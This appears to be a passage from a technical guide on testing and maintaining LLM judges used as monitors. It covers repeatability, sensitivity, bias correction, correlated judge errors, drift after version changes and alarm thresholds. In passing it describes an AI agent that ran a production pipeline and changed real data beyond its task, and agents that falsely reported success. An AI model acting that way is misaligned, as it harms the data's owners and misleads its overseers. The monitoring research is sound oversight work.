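The two kinds of test also differ in whether repeated runs would expose the errors. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the top five models scored 100% when one success in several attempts counted as a pass, so their failures were inconsistent, and a repeatability test has a good chance of finding them. By contrast, *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added failed the same 16% of its 2,876 visual questions on all three runs. For counting questions, the figure was 61.8%.

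Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions, since Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose very easy ones. But a monitor may face both kinds of error. If a judge sometimes miscounts the breaks in a power-line mask, its scores will vary between runs and the team will notice, but if it overlooks the same thin break every time, its scores will be repeatable. A different model may overlook the break too. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

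### Why the same judge can look sensitive or insensitive

DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 24.5% of the overstated claims in the study by Chen and colleagues, but 65% to 69% of the damaged conversations in the MT-Bench test by Hassell and colleagues.

The main reason was probably the size of the edits. Most of the overstated claims differed from the originals by a word or a short phrase. The damage to the conversations could be much larger, such as a new requirement in the user's request that the existing answer did not meet. The studies also counted the judges' responses differently. In a worked example of their tool, Hassell and colleagues counted any fall in the average score, while Chen and colleagues counted only changes large enough to alter the verdict.

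Even within one test, a judge's average detection rate can hide a complete failure on one type of fault. In the worked example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected none of the answers that broke a formatting instruction, although it detected many of those with an unmet requirement. Similarly, a power-line judge could detect every empty mask but no broken lines and still have a respectable average. A monitoring team should therefore set a minimum detection rate for each important fault as well as for the average.

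A judge's measured repeatability also depends on the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least repeatable judge when it graded scientific claims, but the most repeatable of Ayyagari's four judges when it chose between two answers. A slight shift in a judge's assessment can change an exact grade, but it usually doesn't change a choice between a good answer and a clearly worse one.

The studies disagree less about accuracy. In every MT-Bench and maths comparison by Hassell and colleagues, the judge that agreed best with the known labels also detected the most damage, and the least accurate judge detected the least. Repeatability was a much worse guide to accuracy. Gemma 3 4B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench and Search Arena, but the least accurate on both. With only three judges, the evidence is suggestive at best, but it supports giving sensitivity more weight than repeatability when choosing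 between judges that are stable enough to use.

The reported detection rates may still be too high if a language model decided which damaged items to keep. Chen and colleagues used a model to check whether their edits had changed any facts and whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original. The model detected 24.1% of the edits that widened a claim and 8.8% of those that made one more certain. An earlier version of the study included an edit only if this model judged that the edited sentence claimed more. In one group, it rejected all 12 edits that made claims more certain because it identified each change but judged it unimportant.

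A filter like that keeps only the damage a language model can detect, which is also the damage a judge is most likely to detect. Hassell and colleagues used a model to approve edits that needed a judgment about meaning, so their test may have lost some of its hardest items. A team that checks its damaged copies this way should have a person review the ones the model rejects.

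## What a judge that passes both tests can still get wrong

A judge can give similar scores each time it sees the same item, score every damaged item lower and still misjudge the outputs it monitors. For example, all its scores may be too high, or it may miss a type of fault that the tester never introduced. Catching these errors takes evidence that the two tests don't provide, such as a small set of labelled outputs.

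### Scores that are all too high

Both tests depend on differences between a judge's own scores. If the judge adds the same amount, c, to every score, it cancels out:

$$(s_{\text{clean}} + c) - (s_{\text{damaged}} + c) = s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{damaged}}$$

Adding the same amount to every score leaves each item's drop unchanged, so the mean drop and d_z stay the same. The ICC doesn't change either, because it depends on the distances between scores and their averages, and the scores and averages all rise by the same amount.

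Suppose an accurate judge scores four masks twice, before and after damage:

| Mask | Clean | Damaged | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2 |

The next table compares this judge with one that adds a point to every score and one that adds two points but can't go above 5.

| | Accurate | One point too high | Two points too high, capped at 5 |
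|---|---|---|---|
| ICC of clean scores | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Mean drop | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| d_z | 2.60 | 2.60 | 1.79 |
| Damaged masks averaging below 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The tests don't distinguish the first two judges, but an alarm that goes off at scores below 3 would miss half the damaged masks if it used the second judge. When a judge scores two points too high, the cap at 5 hides the noise between runs, so the judge looks perfectly repeatable. A tester would notice all the 5s, but without labels could not tell whether the judge was generous or the masks were good.

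### A steady judge that disagrees with people

Real judges have offsets. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) tested two small models that can run on a local computer as judges. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times with a fixed rubric.

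| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average offset from the human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of the error | 27.7 | 18.6 |

LLaMA was the steadier judge, but it agreed less with people. Its lower correlation could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap widely, but its errors were clearly larger. Disagreement among the nine annotators can't explain the errors, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967.

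Subtracting 23 points from all of LLaMA's scores would remove the offset but leave their correlation with the human scores at 0.275, so the judge was also poor at telling better answers from worse ones. On maths questions, the correlation was only 0.026.

Tiwari did not test the judges on damaged answers, so they might have failed a sensitivity test. The judges are also much weaker than current models, and all the answers came from one very small model. The study does show that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still make large errors.

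### Cues that track the staged damage

A crossed design can separate a judge's response to a bad mask from its response to fog in the photograph, but it works only for cues the tester thinks of. For instance, if the damaged masks all carried the caption "old model", the judge might respond to the caption.

Judges do respond to labels like this. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and Asgari (2026) attached invented labels to texts, stating who had written them or how recent they were. Six judges tended to favour texts labelled as written by an expert, and texts labelled as newer over those labelled as older. Where a label had a strong effect, the judges' explanations rarely mentioned it, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

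A judge's score can change sharply when the output changes and still move in the wrong direction. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges assessed whether another system had correctly matched entries from two databases. Reversing the system's stated decision moved the score by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of cases. But the direction of the change was mixed, and the judges often failed to separate correct decisions from incorrect ones. The models did much better when they made the match themselves without seeing the system's decision.

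Answers damaged on purpose to test a judge may also be damaged by accident. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case in which a length limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts also cut many of the model-written wrong answers to a few words. One judge then chose the correct answer only 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap persisted when the test grew from 50 items to 500, but disappeared when Ballı restored the wrong answers to full length.

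More runs and more items only made the false result look more certain. Ballı found the fault by reading the answers and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating anything. When a fixed rule produces the damage, a program can do part of this check. In a separate trial, the edit silently failed in 20 of 50 cases, and comparing each edited sentence with its original caught all 20.

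### Faults nobody staged

A judge may detect every kind of fault in a test and still miss a common one that the test leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on clinical notes that AI had drafted from recorded consultations. They paired sound notes with copies that had a single error and measured how well each judge's score separated the two, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

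A team that tested judges only on planted false statements would probably have approved some of these. Yet in three published audits of AI-drafted notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. Rewording the prompt and taking votes didn't stop the judges from missing omissions. Making the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the incomplete notes.

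An omission leaves nothing in the note for the judge to question. A power-line mask that misses an entire line may cause the same difficulty, because the missing line has no coloured pixels to inspect. Erasing whole lines from masks would test for this, but the tester has to think of doing so.

### Blind spots shared with the model that wrote the damage

If a language model writes or filters the faulty items for a test, the test will contain only faults that the model can recognise. A judge that overlooks the same kinds of fault as that model could detect 95% of the test faults and still miss every real fault of those kinds.

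Using models from two different companies may not prevent this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the errors of nine LLM judges and found that each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60. This evidence is indirect, because Kohli studied how models judge, not how they write faults. But it is a good reason to take some of the staged faults from real incidents, such as lines that inspectors know a drone has missed.

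### What the tests do well

The tests can rule out a judge without any labels, for example if it gives an empty mask the same score as a good one. Repeatability also limits how accurate a single score can be. Random noise between runs is unrelated to quality, so under the simple model behind the ICC, the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality can't exceed √ICC. For a judge with an ICC of 0.50, that correlation is at most 0.71.

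The tests also take little work. Scoring 200 clean images five times each, then three damaged versions and one control edit of each image once, takes 1,800 calls. Tracing the power lines in 200 images by hand would take about 150 hours at the TTPLA dataset's rate of 45 minutes per image.

The tool built by Hassell and colleagues reports results for each type of edit and lets the team inspect individual failures. Unlike a single accuracy figure, these results also show where a judge fails, so the team knows whether to fix the rubric or the judge's handling of a particular fault. However, Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could pass every test while consistently applying the wrong rubric.

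### Correcting a failure rate with labelled outputs

With a small labelled sample, a team can correct the failure rate that a judge reports. It first chooses a threshold, so that any mask scoring below 3, say, counts as flagged. People then label some masks as good or bad. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad masks that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good masks that it flags. If θ is the true share of bad masks, the share flagged, p, is:

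$$p = \theta \times \text{TPR} + (1-\theta) \times \text{FPR}$$

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to LLM judges:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the judge flags 17% of 10,000 masks, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. The corrected failure rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. This means 1,000 masks are bad, and the judge's 1,700 flags include 800 of them and 900 of the 9,000 good masks. A constant offset doesn't distort this estimate because the two rates already include its effect. But the correction doesn't identify which 900 flags are false.

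The answer is only as precise as the labels allow. With n masks judged, and m_bad and m_good masks labelled, the standard error is approximately:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_{\text{bad}}} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_{\text{good}}}}$$

If people label 200 randomly chosen masks and find 20 bad ones, the 95% interval for the judge-based estimate is about 10% ± 6.3 percentage points. Counting the bad masks among those 200 gives 10% ± 4.2 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues similarly found that human labels alone gave more precise estimates than any of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers. A judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2% would reduce the margin for the masks to 2.3 points.

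The labels can also be used to correct the judge's flag rate on later batches with a different share of bad masks, whereas the simple count applies only to the period it came from. This works only if the TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose the team labelled masks from clear days, and on a foggy day the FPR rises to 30% while the TPR and the true failure rate don't change. The judge will flag 35% of masks, and the corrected estimate of the failure rate will be 36%, when the true rate is 10%.

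Staged faults are a risky substitute for labelled ones. If a judge catches 95% of staged faults but only 50% of real ones, and its false positive rate is 10%, a correction based on the staged faults will give a failure rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 10%. Fox and colleagues found that no threshold chosen on their staged errors carried over to real notes.

Applying the same correction to two systems can reverse their ranking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 on Gemma's.

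Correcting each model separately gave an interval too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, which relies more on the labelled sample when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap between TPR and FPR for each system and making weaker claims when that gap is small. A drone team could do the same for each kind of weather. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another method, which builds TPR and FPR into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs.

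### Agreement among several judges

If three judges each pass a bad mask 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will pass it 0.8% of the time. A unanimous pass would then be strong evidence that a mask is good, even without labels, but LLM judges' errors are often far from independent.

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

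$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

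The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the judges' agreement alone. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that this assumption suits LLM judges poorly because they share training data, architectures and prompt templates. On Kohli's sentence pairs, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote (72.0%).

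Judges' missed errors overlap more on some tasks than others. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning, three judges mostly missed different errors, and together they might have detected more than 98% of all errors. But if any one judge's objection counts as a detection, their false alarms also add up. One of the three flagged 29.6% of the unaltered reasoning.

Adding a different kind of evidence may help more than adding another model. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority of judges detected 87% of planted faults, a program with fixed rules detected 71%, and the two together detected 97%. For power lines, a program could check whether each marked line runs unbroken between towers.

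A team can also use instability to find doubtful verdicts. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) combined disagreement among judges with other signals, including, where available, how far verdicts moved when the answers swapped places or the rubric changed. Averaged over five benchmarks, 14.7% of the verdicts in the half that looked safest by this combined measure were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler measure. The combined measure can help a team decide which verdicts people should review first, but an error that the judges share and that persists through every change would still look safe.

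### Contradictions that need no labels

Disagreement between two judges can prove that one is wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. Suppose they give opposite pass or fail verdicts on 30 of 100 masks. One of them must be wrong each time, so they make at least 30 errors between them, and at least one judge is at most 85% accurate.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends this reasoning to accuracy on each type of verdict. The team states how accurate the judges must be, and a program tries every possible count of correct answers. If no count would let all the judges meet the requirement, the alarm goes off. The worked example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's creators:

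| | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The creators | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Whatever the correct answers are, at least one grader must score below 70% on the true A's, the true B's or the true ties. The creators chose A four times and a tie three times, so they could reach 70% on true A's and true ties only if there were at most five true A's and four true ties. That would leave at least 16 true B's. GPT-4 chose B only ten times, so it could have got at most 62.5% of them right.

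Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm also goes off at a requirement of 50%, but the published counts don't support this. If the correct answers were 6 A's, 14 B's and 5 ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of them, and the creators on 4, 14 and 3, more than half of each type. Measured against experts' votes, both graders did fall below 50% on one type of verdict, but their counts alone can't prove it.

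A correctly calculated alarm has no false positives, provided each item has one right answer. It can't identify which judge is wrong or detect an error that the judges share. Two judges that both score every mask a point too high may never contradict each other, so finding that offset still requires some labelled masks.

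## Setting alarms and checking the judge over time

A team that knows how noisy its judge is can work out how far a score has to fall to justify an alarm. The team then has to keep checking that the judge scores as it did in the tests, because a new model version or software update can change the scores.

### The smallest change that exceeds noise

Suppose a drone photographs the same power line on two days, and the judge scores the mask once each day. Because both scores contain noise, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × s_w even if the masks are equally good, where s_w is the within-item standard deviation. If the noise is roughly normal, about 95% of such differences will lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Medical researchers call this limit the smallest detectable change (SDC):

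$$\text{SDC} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times s_w$$

With an s_w of 0.6 points, the SDC is 1.66 points, so a judge that returns one whole number per image would have to lower its score by two points before the team could rule out noise. If each day's score is the average of five independent calls, the SDC falls by a factor of √5, to 0.74 points.

The scores in Yagubyan's study were about this noisy, but the average scores for competing answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points. Reducing the SDC to 0.36 would take 22 calls per answer, and reducing it to 0.19 would take 77.

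When the true drop equals the SDC of 1.66 points, the measured drop will exceed the limit only about half the time, since noise is as likely to shrink the measured drop as to enlarge it. With single calls, the true drop has to be about 2.4 points for the monitor to catch it 80% of the time. A change larger than the SDC may also be unimportant, or may reflect something other than quality, as *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults*, a study of brain stimulation, notes.

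An alarm with a fixed threshold involves only one noisy score, so the √2 doesn't apply. Suppose the alarm goes off when the score is below 3, the judge can return fractions, and a mask's long-run average score is 3.5. A single call will set off the alarm about 20% of the time, and an average of five calls about 3% of the time.

### One frame or a whole fleet

Run-to-run noise mostly cancels out in a fleet's daily average, so the choice of images matters more. Suppose a team compares the average score of 500 images from one day with that of 500 different images from the next. If image quality has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the smallest detectable change in the average is 0.17 points. A perfectly repeatable judge would reduce this only to 0.15 points.

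Clinical questionnaires have the same gap between individuals and groups. In *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache*, a patient's score on one questionnaire had to worsen by up to 28 points before the change exceeded measurement error. For the average of a group, about 8 points was enough.

An average can also hide an important fault. If one mask in 500 drops from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.008 points. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild decline in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, but one that tracked each topic separately did. A drone team could keep separate averages for each region and each kind of weather.

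### What extra calls cannot fix

Averaging more calls reduces noise but leaves any consistent error in place. If a judge scores b points too high on average, the typical error of an average of K calls is:

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s_w^2}{K}}$$

If b is 1 point and s_w is 0.6, the typical error is 1.17 points for one call, 1.04 for five and 1.00 for a hundred. Paying for 99 extra calls would make the team's score very precise, but it would still be one point too high.

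*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found large errors of this kind in an August 2026 audit of 12 judges that scored student essays. Nine judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the nine, scored Portuguese essays 189 points below the human reference on a scale from 0 to 1,000, even with three calls averaged.

Majority votes have the same limitation. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested a small Qwen3 model with one, three and five votes on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. The model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors on repeated calls was at least 0.944, so the extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

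A panel of judges with similar biases can be just as misleading. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that averaging 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 cuts the noise to 0.29 times that of a single evaluator, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good judge will raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 masks are faulty, and the judge flags 90% of the faulty masks and 5% of the good ones:

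| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. In general, with θ again standing for the share of faulty masks, and TPR and FPR for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates:

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\theta \times \text{TPR}}{\theta \times \text{TPR} + (1-\theta) \times \text{FPR}}$$

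Raising the TPR to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real to only 17%, while cutting the FPR to 1% would increase it to 48%. When faults are rare, a team gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few faults.

*HALLMARK* (2026) shows this with tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were invented, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected fewer of the invented references, but 9.3% of its flags would be correct because it flagged far fewer genuine ones.

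Calling the judge again to confirm each alarm removes only the false alarms that it doesn't repeat. If errors on the two calls were independent, requiring both to flag a mask would leave 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones, so 77% would be real. But if a shadow that resembles a broken line misleads the judge every time, the second call will confirm the false alarm. A team can measure how often this happens by rerunning the judge on a few hundred flagged masks and having people check the ones it flags again.

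It also helps to compare the judge with random selection. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to find sessions in which an AI agent reported success but had failed. When each method flagged 10% of the sessions, the strongest LLM judge caught 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% for random selection. A small trained classifier caught 72%, but half of its flags were wrong. The paper therefore recommends using the classifier to choose cases for human review, not as an autonomous monitor.

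### Thresholds belong to one judge

A threshold that suits one judge may be badly wrong for another. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) used 16 models to score 2,904 coding-agent sessions in July 2026. A language model had inserted a failure into each session, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. The judges rated the failure's seriousness from 1 to 10, so a high score is bad here.

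Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two sessions in detail. In the first, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed real data. In the second, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, but tokens of that type are public by design.

| Judge | Ran the production pipeline | Saved the public token |
|---|---|---|
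| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If the alarm went off at 7 or above, GPT-5.4 would correctly flag only the first session, but Opus 4.8 would flag neither. Lowering the threshold to 5 would correct the result for Opus 4.8 but make GPT-5.4 flag both. No threshold would work for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each gave the two sessions the same score. A sixth judge, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave the harmless token an 8.

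The reference scores came from a more elaborate set of language models that were told which failure each session contained. Apollo Research's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand, but the results still measure agreement with other models. This limitation matters less when comparing judges with one another, and the differences between the judges are large.

The best judge also depends on the alarm rule. Opus 4.8 ranked the sessions best, so it suits a rule where people review the 50 worst sessions in each batch. A fixed threshold needs accurate scores, and GPT-5.5 came closest to the reference scores. Averaging the two models' scores beat either alone on both measures, and averaging different models generally helped more than averaging repeated calls to one model. Errors were most alike within the Claude and GPT families, so a second model from another provider is usually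 the better addition.

A team can avoid choosing a threshold by reviewing a fixed number of the lowest-scoring cases each day. If a judge scores every mask a point too high, the 100 lowest-scoring masks are still the same. But the team will review 100 masks a day whether there are no faults or 500.

A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't show where to put the threshold. In Sunkavalli's audit of Portuguese essay scoring, all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. With a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest judges, Amazon's Nova Lite, would have failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. Correcting its average offset with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed despite failing human scores.

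### Rescoring fixed check items

A team can check its judge for changes by rescoring a fixed set of items on a schedule. The images and masks in the set never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge or the software around it. The set should include good masks, harmlessly edited ones, and masks with mild and severe damage. If it contained only good masks, the team could miss a loss of sensitivity to broken lines, because the average score for good masks could stay the same.

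The team can detect a change in the judge without labels by comparing its old and new scores on the check items, but they need labels to tell whether the new scores are better.

The number of check items depends on the smallest shift that matters, δ. To detect it 80% of the time with a test at the 5% level, the team needs about:

$$m = \left(\frac{2.8 \times s_\Delta}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here s_Δ is the standard deviation, across items, of the change in score. With one call per item before and one after, and an s_w of 0.6, s_Δ is at least 0.85. At 0.85, detecting a half-point shift takes about 23 items, and a 0.2-point shift about 140. If the judge's scores change more on some items than on others, s_Δ is larger and the team needs more items.

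Sunkavalli's data give similar numbers. Rescoring 20 essays would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth change moved scores by only 19 points out of 1,000, and detecting it would have taken about 100 essays.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one check in 20, so a team that runs an independent test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li simulated a common version of this practice, which tests a moving window of recent scores after every new check. It gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

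Li's alternative works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each check:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[1 + \lambda_i (q_0 - g_i)\right]$$

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and a human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, set before the next score is known. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the team looks. If the judge becomes stricter, the stake tends to grow. For example, if q₀ is 0.5, λ is 1 and every new gap is 0.45, each check multiplies the stake by 1.05, and it passes 100 after 95 checks. A second bet with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge.

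The method gave false alarms in 2 of 60 runs in which nothing changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs using 200 check items and rescoring one after every five outputs. It detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs using 50 check items and rescoring one after every 20 outputs.

Too few checks can also lead a team to mistake a change in the judge for a decline in the system. Li simulated a judge that suddenly became much stricter, which made the monitored system look worse. With the smaller set of checks, the alarm for the system usually went off first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. With the larger set, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60. A simple precaution is to rescore every check item as soon as the main alarm goes off, before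 anyone repairs a system that may be working.

### Changes in the software around the model

A judge's scores can change even if the team keeps the same model and prompt. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) used two judges to label how compressed language models responded to stereotypes. In November 2026, both judges labelled 150 answers again, a day after the first round. Gemini had initially labelled 75 of them as endorsing a stereotype. In the second round, it gave 24 of those a different label and moved none of the other 75 into that category. Ordinary noise would probably have moved some answers each way. Claude changed its decision on whether an answer endorsed the stereotype for only seven of the 150.

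The likely cause was the program Ferrara used to send requests to Gemini. It had updated itself between the two rounds and begun adding about 520 tokens (words or parts of words) before the prompt. When Ferrara rescored one group of answers later, Gemini's rate of "endorse" labels fell from 12.5% to 8.5%. Ferrara treated a rise of 3 points as enough to fail a compressed model, so a 4-point shift could have changed a result.

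Ferrara then turned off automatic updates and relabelled samples from the affected groups on a single day so that their rates were comparable. A monitoring team should record the version of every program that handles its images before they reach the judge. Logging the number of input tokens per call would also have revealed this change, with very little effort.

To check for changes in the judges, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. Claude Sonnet 4 failed all 12 checks because its provider had withdrawn access to it. Any judge accessed through a provider may become unavailable in this way, so it helps to have tested a replacement in advance.

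### After a version change

New versions of a model can shift scores a long way, and in either direction. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested moved the average essay score by more than chance could explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
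| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The largest shift is 13% of the scale. On a chart that combined scores from Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, it would have looked like a sharp decline in the students' writing.

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version becomes stricter or more lenient but still agrees with human scores just as closely. The results refuted this, because agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. A team that tracked only agreement might notice a new version, but it would need more items and would not learn which way the scores had moved.

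A newer judge isn't necessarily better. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of judgments. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size brought a clear gain, and only on two of the four sets. None of the MiniMax releases was clearly better than the one before. Their experiment with debating judges also shows why a team should keep the judges' raw replies. The software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so the researchers could not tell how much of the apparent benefit came from the debate.

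The worst version change in these studies left the judge largely unable to tell items apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used old and new versions of three models to score research proposals. After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so a person reading them would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

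This is why a team should rerun both tests after every version change. A judge that gives almost everything the same score would probably pass a repeatability test, while a sensitivity test would expose it. In Zhang and Yang's data, the gap between sound and flawed proposals shrank from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. They propose spending about 200 calls on check items before switching, and asking three questions in order:

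| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge still tell items apart? | More than half the scores are identical, or good and flawed items score almost the same | Keep the new version out of use |
| Has the order of the items changed? | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself | Rescore old items, or stay with the old version |
| Have scores only moved up or down? | More than 10% of items cross the threshold | Adjust the scores or the threshold |

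Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing most of their data, so the limits are a starting point. The rule then gave a sensible diagnosis for two more pairs of models.

The order of the questions matters because moving the threshold can fix only the last problem. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3, scores fell for weak proposals and rose for strong ones, so subtracting a constant from every score would have made the shift worse for one group. The result may also apply to only one kind of item, since the Mistral update that failed on research proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

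### When to send a case to a person

Cases near the threshold are the obvious ones to send to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a rule for fact-checking judges, which accepts a confident verdict, searches the web if the judge is unsure, and passes the case to a person if the judge is still unsure. For a power-line mask, four more calls to the judge could replace the web search. With an s_w of 0.6, the average of the five scores has a margin of error of about 0.5 points, so if the alarm goes off below 3, masks that average between 2.5 and 3.5 would go to a person.

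This rule handles noise but not faults that the judge consistently overlooks. A person should also check masks with unreadable verdicts and masks from conditions, such as fog, in which the judge did badly on the sensitivity test.

Whether to review a mask depends on what a review and a missed fault each cost. If a review costs $2 and a missed fault costs $1,000, a reliable review is worth paying for when the chance of a fault is above 0.2%. In the base-rate example, a flagged mask has a 15% chance of being faulty, so every alarm is worth reviewing even though most are false. Unflagged masks each have about a 0.1% chance of being faulty, which is too low to justify reviewing them all.

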